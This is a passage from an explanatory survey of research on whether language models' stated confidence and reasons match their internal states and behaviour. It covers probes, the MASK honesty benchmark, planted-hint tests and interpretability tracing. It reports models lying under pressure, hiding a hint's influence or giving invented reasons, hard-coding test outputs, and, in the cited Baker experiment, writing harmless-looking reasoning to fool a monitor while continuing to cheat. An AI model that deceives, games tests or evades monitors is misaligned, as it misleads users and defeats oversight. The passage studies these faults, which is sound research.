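Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error on unfamiliar sets, 12 points, but its confidence was easy to predict. Within a set of questions, the confidence behind its different hedges varied by only about 8% around the average. If "certainly" and "perhaps" go with nearly the same confidence, a reader learns little from which one the model uses.

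Most models did rank their expressions in a similar order from one set to another, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so whether these two models hedge is more informative than which hedge they use.

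### What the network holds and what the model says

A model may fail to report its chance of being right even when its internal activity contains good information about that chance. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three families of models with seven or eight billion parameters. At each layer, these models represent the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of possible lists.

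Researchers trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, using the model's internal activity when it was asked only for an answer. They trained another to predict the confidence figure the model would state, using its activity when it was asked only for that figure. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual success rate. The two probes' weights pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

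Miao and Ungar conclude that the network holds the information but the model does not use it when it states a confidence figure. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues had found that stated confidence figures draw on information gathered from the answer. The two findings are compatible because Miao and Ungar asked for the figure before the model had written an answer.

The separation is less clear-cut than a cosine of 0.04 suggests. Probes at right angles can still give related predictions if the numbers they read tend to rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar partly address this by comparing ten directions for each quantity, and found them about as far apart as random directions. But when they defined each direction as average activity in high cases minus average activity in low cases, the cosine reached 0.26. It fell to −0.63 when they asked the model for a confidence figure and a solution in the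 same reply. The separation therefore depends on the method and the prompt.

They also tried to correct the stated figures. They compared a model's activity when it stated high and low confidence, and found a pattern that raised the figure when added to the network's activity and lowered it when subtracted. On mathematics questions, this could move Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65% up to 99% or down to 23%. For each question, they then used the first probe to estimate the model's chance of success and added enough of the pattern to make the stated figure match that estimate.

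| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, though these figures give a range of 3.4 to 10.6 times. The results cover only mathematics, and nobody knows yet whether the method would work as well in much larger models. Like Damani's training method, it needs an answer key, because the probe learns from questions that someone has marked.

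### Training the words to match

Cacioli tried to get a similar result by training. He had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then trained it to state a confidence that rose from 5% if none of the ten answers was right to 95% if all were. He publicly registered the plan and rules for when to stop before collecting any results.

The registered experiment failed. The model's score for separating its right answers from its wrong ones fell from 0.554 to 0.509, barely above chance, and the researcher had to stop under the experiment's rules. The score improved only in his later, exploratory version, which restored the questions the model usually got wrong. When he shuffled that version's confidence targets among the questions, the score was 0.501, so the gain did not come from practice at writing numbers.

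Cacioli describes his targets as measures of the model's self-consistency, but they are based on how many of its answers were correct, not how many matched each other. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, its target was 5%, although a faithful figure would be close to 100%. He therefore trained the model for calibration at least as much as for faithfulness.

Pres and colleagues propose training models for self-consistency directly, which often needs no answer key. Developers usually grade each output separately. Under this proposal, they would also grade sets of related outputs by whether they fit together. One version of the training goal is

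$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training objective, $\phi$ is 0 if a set of outputs is consistent and −1 if it is not, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. Some rules would compare ordinary answers. For example, a diagnosis should not change because the patient says he hopes the mole is harmless. Others would compare a model's description of itself with its behaviour, so a rule could require a stated 85% to match the share of repeated answers that agree.

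A system that says 85% but repeats its diagnosis only 55 times in 100 could satisfy that rule by lowering the figure to 55% or by learning to repeat the diagnosis more often. The second change would make the figure faithful without making the diagnosis any better. The system could even satisfy the rule by saying "benign, 100%" every time. Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary objective in the formula to rule out such trivial solutions. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with the user, so the choice of rule and training data matters.

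### Saying otherwise under pressure

A model may give one answer when asked plainly and another when it has a reason to mislead. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces 1,500 tests to detect this. Each concerns a fact anyone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

The tester first gives the model a prompt that encourages a false statement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of prompt in MASK. In one, the tester gives the model the facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something else. In others, the tester asks it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, make up statistics, or stand by a falsehood it has already told.

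The tester then asks about the same fact three times without pressure. For a yes/no fact, the tester also asks two questions about related details. When all these answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A language model identifies what each reply asserts, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. If they conflict, the tester records a lie. The tester scores accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is honest but inaccurate.

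When Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The team also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its statement had been true, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies matched the test's result 83.6% of the time.

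Anthropic's models have since scored higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the company's test results, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate in 2025 corresponds to an honesty rate of 73.4%. The comparison is rough because 1,000 of the tests are public and newer models may have been trained on them. Scale Labs reduces this problem by using private examples for its MASK leaderboard.

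The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can also raise its score by evading the question or having no consistent belief. If a model is honest in 40 of 100 tests, evades in 40 and lies in 20, its honesty score is 80%, but it is honest in only two-thirds of the tests where it doesn't evade. In a LessWrong discussion, *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader suggested a score that counts only honest answers and lies. The benchmark's team replied that their appendix has a similar measure, which leaves out cases with no belief but keeps evasions.

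The counting rule may also explain part of the link between model size and dishonesty. Ren and colleagues found that larger models give consistent neutral answers more often, so more of their responses are eligible to be counted as lies.

### Whether there is a state to match

All of these tests compare a model's words with something the researchers treat as its belief or confidence. A critic can object that a model has no beliefs for its words to match. Ren and colleagues accept that a model without beliefs could not lie in the usual sense of saying something it believes to be false, but they argue that models do hold something like beliefs. A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris uses that fact across many questions, and a network trained on the board game Othello keeps an internal record of the board.

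That is reasonable evidence for stable beliefs about well-known facts, but weaker evidence for degrees of confidence, where the proxies can give different results. On competition mathematics, Gani and colleagues rated the confidence expressed in the wording of DeepSeek-R1-8B's reasoning at 83% on average. The model's average confidence was 91% by token probabilities and 73% by repeated continuations, so the wording understated its confidence by the first measure and overstated it by the second. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single signal of uncertainty for their words to express.

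One reply is to grade the stated confidence as an instrument reading. A fuel gauge has no beliefs, but its reading is wrong when it shows half full and the tank is nearly empty. In the same way, if a system states 85% confidence in a diagnosis but repeats that diagnosis only 55 times in 100, then 85% is wrong as a reading of how often it repeats the diagnosis. A grader can establish this without deciding whether the system believes anything.

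This reply leaves open what a model's stated confidence is supposed to measure. A fuel gauge is built to measure fuel, but nobody has decided whether a model's "85%" should match how often it gives the same answer when asked again, its token probabilities or the output of a probe. Liang and colleagues recommend choosing a measure of uncertainty according to what it is meant to predict, such as whether an answer is correct or whether it fits a document the user supplied. A patient mostly wants to know whether a diagnosis is right, and consistent answers don't show that, because a system can repeat the same wrong diagnosis every time.

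The reply also leaves out intent, which the usual definition of lying requires. Ren and colleagues wrote their tests so that a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, but they did not check whether the model meant it to. A fixed error will show up in every situation, but a model that misleads on purpose may answer correctly when a false answer would bring no advantage. Repeating the question under neutral conditions can therefore miss deliberate deception, so a grader also has to test the model in situations where a false answer would bring some advantage.

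## Changing the input to test an AI system's stated reasons

Asking a system the same question 20 times shows how consistent its answer is, but not what led to it. To find out whether a regular border led to "benign", a grader has to change something the system sees and check whether the diagnosis changes. Nisbett and Wilson tested people's reasons this way. AI systems are easier to test than people, because a researcher can show the same system the same file with one detail changed, and it will not remember the earlier version.

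### Planting a hint

The best-known test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the system admits to using it. For the skin-lesion system, it would go like this:

1. Show the system 1,000 photographs and record its diagnoses.
2. Show them again, with a line in the notes saying that the referring doctor thinks the lesion is benign.
3. Keep the lesions that the system called malignant without the hint and benign with it. Suppose there are 200.
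4. Count how many of the 200 stated reasons mention the doctor's opinion as an influence. If 50 do, the score is 25%.

The score needs a correction because an unsure system will sometimes switch answers without any hint. If 40 lesions go from malignant to benign between two runs without the hint, then the doctor's opinion probably didn't cause about 40 of the 200 switches, and the system was right not to mention it in those cases. The score would then be about 50 out of 160, or 31%.

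Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for written reasoning in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the correct option in the prompt's multiple-choice examples was always in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models justified the wrong answers in their explanations and never mentioned the pattern.

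In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models. They added a hint to the question, such as "the answer is C", and checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study that year, James Chua and Owain Evans found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and only 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the score depends on the hints and the counting rules as well as on the model.

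Counts published in 2026 vary even more. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, added hints to graduate-level science questions and had four larger models judge the reasoning. When the hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged its influence 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A second model that read its reasoning could detect only 12% of the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. All three tested models are open, so these figures are a poor guide to the leading commercial models of 2026.

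The test may be becoming less useful for the strongest models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves too few switched answers to study. They quote Anthropic's statement in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Weaker models still follow hints readily. In Hase and Potts's tests, hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to 35% of general-knowledge questions.

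### False, incomplete and vague reasons

A reason that fails to mention a hint may still be true. A grader who can retouch the photograph and edit the notes can separate three faults:

| Stated reason | What the tests show | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Because its border is regular" | A ragged border never changes the diagnosis. | The reason is false. |
| "Because its border is regular" | A ragged border often changes the diagnosis, and so does deleting the referring doctor's opinion. | The reason is true but omits a cause. |
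| "Because of the overall clinical picture" | No single change could contradict it. | The reason is too vague to test. |

The result in the top row is easy to misread. If the regular border and the doctor's opinion were each enough for a diagnosis of "benign", changing either one alone would leave the diagnosis the same, and a grader might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The grader has to change them together as well as separately.

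An explanation can leave out a cause and still be true, since "because" does not mean "only because". Someone who says that a match lit because she struck it is not denying that oxygen was needed. The explanation becomes false if the system claims to have used only the border, or denies that the doctor's opinion affected it. An omission can also mislead without making the explanation false, like the omissions in the *Omnicare* case. A patient who hears "because its border is regular" may think she has an independent second opinion, when the system was partly repeating the doctor's.

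Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a faithful explanation must disclose the critical causes but does not have to list every computation. If a model also used an unmentioned shortcut, they call its written reasoning "lossy, not false". But they call reasoning that hides the influence of a hint actively misleading, because it describes a decision process the model did not use.

The planted-hint test alone cannot show that, because it changes only the hint, and the border may still have influenced the answer most. Barez and colleagues acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's warning that counting mentions of the hint can overstate unfaithfulness. They also point out that it can understate unfaithfulness, because a model that always mentions the hint may still give other reasons that had no effect on its answer.

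AI judges are of limited help in finding omissions. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step and deleted 10% to 70% of the middle steps. They asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini to rate the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of those steps deleted, the average rating was around 3. Checking for a known hint is easier than noticing an unknown gap, but a grader should not rely on an AI judge to confirm that a reason leaves nothing out.

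### Editing the written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers can also edit the reasoning without changing the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, removed steps or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model working out the square root of 144 still answers 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12".

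This shows that the model did not need the step, but it might have used the step when it was there. Barez and colleagues note that models often have several internal routes to the same answer, and when one is blocked, another can take over. An edited passage may also differ so much from the model's own writing that the difference alone makes the model behave strangely.

How much the reasoning matters depends on how hard the task is for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the skin-lesion system had written "the border is regular", they would in effect have changed it to "the border is ragged" and let the system finish. Sometimes the model silently ignored the corrupted step, sometimes it corrected the step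 in writing, and sometimes it followed the error to a wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model:

| Questions | Usual accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

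The type of error could have confounded the results, since Jia and Mu mostly changed numbers in the mathematics and inserted false statements elsewhere. To check this, they swapped the two. False statements led to a wrong answer in only 6.5% of cases in school mathematics, while changed numbers did so in 64.5% in a harder kind of arithmetic. Task difficulty therefore mattered far more than the type of error.

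The last column of the table is more reliable than the two before it. When Jia and Mu reworded the instructions to their AI judge, the share of cases it classed as "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89%, but the share of wrong answers stayed the same. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B. It was weaker in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and that model followed fewer errors.

Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning, so a reader can learn nothing from the text about how it got the answer. A more modest explanation is that a model good enough to solve a problem is also good enough to get past a mistake in its written reasoning. It may still have relied on the rest of that reasoning. The results for hard tasks are easier to interpret. If a corrupted step leads to a wrong answer, the written reasoning can affect the answer, though it could still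 omit a hint that shaped the reasoning.

### Measuring where the answer's information comes from

Jia, Benton and Easley wanted a test that would not need a new hint or edit for each task. They treat the question as a source of information, and ask whether that information reaches the answer through the written reasoning or bypasses it. With $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the written reasoning and $A$ for the answer, they define three properties:

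- The reasoning is *sufficient* if someone who reads only the reasoning is left with little uncertainty about the answer. In symbols, $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- It is *complete* if, once the reader knows the reasoning, the prompt adds almost nothing that helps predict the answer, so that $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- It is *necessary* if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

They estimate the last two partly from how sensitive the answer is to each token of the text. If $g_t$ is the sensitivity to token $t$, the share that comes from the reasoning is

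$$\frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}$$

where the lower sum covers the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. If the prompt accounts for 3 units of sensitivity, the reasoning for 6 and the answer's own tokens for 1, the reasoning's share is 60%. A large share for the prompt suggests a shortcut.

Jia and colleagues checked these measures by testing whether each ranked Qwen3-8B above the DeepSeek model, as the counts of acknowledged hints did. The uncertainty and sensitivity measures did, but a measure of necessity based on blocking the model's access to its reasoning ranked the two models in the opposite order. This is weak validation, because even a meaningless measure has a 50% chance of ranking two models correctly.

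The approach can also fail to detect when reasoning omits the influence of a hint. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a detailed argument for "benign", and the model then bases its answer on that argument. Because the hint affects the answer through the reasoning, the reasoning could score well on all three properties without mentioning the hint. Turpin's models, which wrote long arguments for the option in the favoured position, may have worked like this.

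Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, identify which earlier steps logically support each step in a chain of reasoning. They then measure how much the model's prediction of that step depends on the supporting steps ($D_2$) and how much on other earlier steps ($D_1$). The unfaithful share is $D_1/(D_1 + D_2)$. Suppose a system writes that a lesion is low-risk because of its border and colour, but an earlier remark about the patient's age also made that sentence more likely. If the border and colour contribute 0.6 units of information and the age contributes 0.2, the unfaithful share is 25%.

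On mathematics and questions that combine several facts, the model tended to be less certain of answers with a higher unfaithful share. But the share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right, so a correct answer is little evidence that the reasoning behind it was faithful. The measure takes the question as given, so, like the previous measure, it can miss a hint planted in the question.

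### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A useful reason should help a listener predict what the system will do next. Someone told that a system called a lesion benign "because its border is regular" should expect a different answer for a ragged one. Mayne and colleagues turned this into a score. They gave a model a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected its answer and explanation. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ its accuracy with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) is

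$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. A gain of 100% means the explanation allows perfect prediction, zero means it doesn't help, and a negative gain means it makes predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Most of the pairs came from real records and differed in one or two details. Five models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the tested models' answers. Every tested model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%. A gain of 100% is out of reach because models sometimes answer the same question differently, but Qwen3-32B could still have reached 78%, and it scored 36%.

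Some explanations were badly wrong. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a driverless car would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, explaining that when the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Explanations were least helpful in moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, and most helpful for diagnosing diabetes, with an average gain of 43%.

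An explanation might help simply because it is sensible, whichever model writes it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Models explained | Gain from their own explanations | Gain from an outside model's | Outside gain as a share of own |
|---|---|---|---|
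| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The models' own explanations were better than an outsider's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points before rounding. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. The table also shows that the outsider's explanation was about nine-tenths as useful, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers could guess most of what the participants reported.

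Even the remaining advantage does not establish privileged access, because the outside models had only one of the model's answers to go on. If a model generally gives great weight to cholesterol, that tendency will show up in its explanation and in its answer about the next patient. An outsider who had seen enough of the model's answers could learn about it too.

The predictors in that study were all AI models, and people may benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer variations on yes/no trivia questions. The volunteers first saw only GPT-4's answer to the original question, then in a second phase also saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

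By Mayne's formula, that is a gain of about 5%. It amounts to roughly 15 more correct guesses in 700, which could be luck. The rise in confidence is much larger, as it was in Oskamp's life-story experiment. One of GPT-4's explanations compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

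AI judges gained far more from the same kind of explanations, about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. Their predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different models and questions. But a score from AI judges is weak evidence that an explanation will help a patient or a doctor.

### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

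Planted hints and tables of patient data are artificial. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in a large collection of prompts, mostly from real people's conversations with ChatGPT. Their automated procedure has four steps:

1. Run a model on tens of thousands of these prompts, collecting 30 replies to each.
2. Have an investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the replies and flag unexpected behaviour.
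3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause, collecting new replies each time.
4. Have a separate AI judge rate how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

Gemma-3-27B said that a random-number function in a user's program would return values from 2 to 9 for the inputs 10 and 2, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies. The code called the inputs "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. In another case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love".

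Many of the investigator's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues don't treat them as the truth and instead test narrower claims, such as "renaming the inputs would change this behaviour". A claim counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by 15 or less. Renaming the inputs changed it by 83 points. They score a method of explaining behaviour by whether it helps a predictor tell the true claims from the false ones. The labels come from rerunning the model, so they don't depend on the investigator's opinion. But the researchers leave out effects between 15 and 50 points and filter out unstable behaviour, which makes the test cases more clear-cut than those in ordinary use.

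By this standard, three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits just as well from the conversation alone as with the tools.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested for privileged access more strictly than Mayne and colleagues had. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Both models were trained on the same data about each model's behaviour, and both predicted it equally well. Any privileged access these two models had gave them no detectable advantage, though a larger model might have more.

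### Whether written reasoning is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that unverified written reasoning does not explain a model's answer, and that researchers often forget this. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about step-by-step reasoning. In 21.7%, the method or safety argument depended on the reasoning being an accurate account of how the model worked. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. Mayne and colleagues answer that stated reasons are imperfect but carry real information about how a model decides, and that discarding them would be a mistake.

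The two sides mostly rely on different measures. The critics' main evidence comes from tests with planted hints. Researchers keep only the cases where a hint changed the answer, then check whether the model mentioned it. These tests are designed to find omissions, and a reason earns no credit for anything else it gets right. Prediction tests average over ordinary cases, and a reason earns credit for any information that helps with the prediction, even if it leaves out something important.

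The same explanations can therefore fail one test and pass the other. Suppose the skin-lesion system decides 80 of 100 cases by the border and the other 20 by the referring doctor's opinion, but cites the border every time. It scores zero on the planted-hint test but does well on a prediction test, because people who read its explanation can correctly predict its answers to retouched photographs in most of the 80 cases.

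Both sides are right about what they measured, but only the critics' standard fits the word "because". An explanation can improve predictions by revealing a model's general opinions, even if those opinions played no part in the answer being explained. An average also can't tell a patient whether the explanation of her own diagnosis is reliable. If up to 15% of explanations are so misleading that every predictor goes wrong, and she can't tell which, she needs a separate test of hers. Mayne and colleagues concede that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety is critical, while Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using written reasoning to communicate with models and monitor them. Both positions support treating a stated reason as a hypothesis that a grader can test by changing the input.

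### Training models to give truer reasons

Hase and Potts turned the prediction test into a training method, which they call *counterfactual simulation training*. They plant a hint in a question and have a model reason and answer. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the answer would have been without the hint. If the prediction is right, the reasoning becomes a training example for the first model. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to mention the hint's influence, and the researchers keep the new version if it leads to a correct prediction.

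The training is meant to make the model say when it follows a hint, not to stop it from following hints. In one test, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat the last donut when her husband had said he was saving it, and added that she didn't think so. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and did not mention her opinion as an influence. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

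A model could game this training by blaming the hint every time, so Hase and Potts also count false confessions. Their score is

$$\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected} \times \text{share of uninfluenced answers cleared}}$$

A model that gave the hint as its reason for every answer would score zero. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the share of influenced answers a reader could detect from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases.

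The gains carried over to some new hints but not to others. Qwen3-235B, trained on six kinds of hint, improved from 35% to 70% on six different kinds. All of these hints pointed towards an answer. On hints against an answer, such as a label marking it incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. Training on hints did not help with general changes to a question, such as asking about the least instead of the most. Training directly on such changes improved predictions by only about two percentage points. On two of the four sets of questions, this improvement came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from its reasoning becoming more informative.

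More varied training may generalize better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the effects of edits to real conversations, with no hint questions in the training data. The models then got better at judging whether removing a planted hint would change their answer. They had more trouble stating the cause. After training, the larger of two models correctly attributed its answer to the hint 68% of the time, up from 59%, but the smaller one did not improve. On the real conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

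Jia and colleagues leave the reward unchanged but weaken the direct path from the question to the answer during training, so the model has to rely more on what it writes. They report that this made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning, including cheating on programming tasks by hard-coding the tests' expected outputs.

Rewarding reasoning for how it looks can make it misleading. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and others in which the reward depended partly on a monitor's verdict on the models' reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. Hase and Potts avoid this incentive by rewarding reasoning that helps a reader predict the answer, so a model gains by admitting what influenced it. But their hints gave the model no motive to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues say it is still unknown whether models that give faithful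 reasons in such harmless settings would also do so when they had something to hide.

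## Looking inside the model to test what it says about itself

A grader can edit a photograph and learn that a lesion's border affects a system's diagnosis, but not how. Researchers with access to the network can trace some of the steps between the border and the diagnosis, and change them. They can then compare the model's account of its own processing with what they found or changed.

### Reading and altering a concept

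A model's internal activity consists of the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces for every token. A concept such as bread tends to shift the numbers in a consistent way, and researchers can find that shift by subtraction. They record the activity $h_{\text{bread}}$ when they ask the model about bread, and subtract the average activity $\bar{h}$ when they ask about other things:

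$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h}$$

If the lists had only two numbers, (4, 2) for bread and (1, 2) on average, subtracting the average would give (3, 0), which is the concept's *direction*. Researchers read the concept by measuring how far the model's current activity points in that direction. They alter it by adding or subtracting some multiple of the direction. For example, adding the direction once changes activity of (0, 5) to (3, 5).

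Researchers can also train a second network to break the model's activity down into millions of *features*, few of which are active at once. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Detecting a concept inside a model shows only that it is present, so researchers have to alter it to find out whether it affects the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active although the question never mentioned Texas. When they replaced those features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

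In a medical example from the same study, the model's stated reason was true. The team described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested disturbed vision, explaining that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before it answered. When the team suppressed them, the model suggested asking about poor appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct problem. Preeclampsia was therefore a real cause of the first answer.

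### How the model added 36 and 59

The clearest example of a false reason involves a simple sum. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. They traced two parallel paths inside the model. One estimated the sum as "near 92". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the last digit of the sum, 5. Together, these results give 95.

When the team asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The arithmetic in this explanation is correct, but the team found no such procedure inside the model. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add through training that adjusted the network directly. Like the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, the model gave the explanation an outsider would have guessed.

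The evidence that the model used the last-digit feature is stronger than the evidence that it didn't carry. The feature was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, which it could get by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Swapping the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, so the feature does affect answers. However, the tracing method works on a simplified stand-in for the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it could have missed a carrying step. Even so, the two paths it found can produce 95 without one.

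*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number when Anthropic's interpretability tools found no trace of a calculation. The tools capture only a fraction of what the network does, so finding no trace is weaker evidence than changing a feature and getting a different answer.

### Do the concepts behind the reasoning affect the answer?

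Tracing one sum takes a lot of work, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, devised a test that a program can repeat over many questions. They used five open models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, and questions about mathematics, logic and science. Each model answered directly in one run, and after written reasoning in another. In both runs, the team recorded which features were active at the point where the model was about to answer. They then deleted the features common to both from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

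$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer without the shared features})$$

If the probability fell from 90% to 30%, $\Delta p$ would be 0.60. Deleting the same number of other features, chosen at random, had almost no effect, so the shared features did matter. But the amount of overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of how much the shared features mattered. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with 50% expected by chance. The written reasoning also omitted some features that strongly affected the answer.

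This supports the point that similar activity does not prove a shared cause, but it is less convincing as a measure of faithfulness. Because the team recorded both runs just before the answer, some shared features may represent the answer itself. Deleting those features would make the answer less likely even if the written reasoning had played no part in choosing it. The method also tests features inside the network rather than the written reasoning, so a grader still has to check whether a feature that affects the answer corresponds to the reason the model gave.

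### Concept injection

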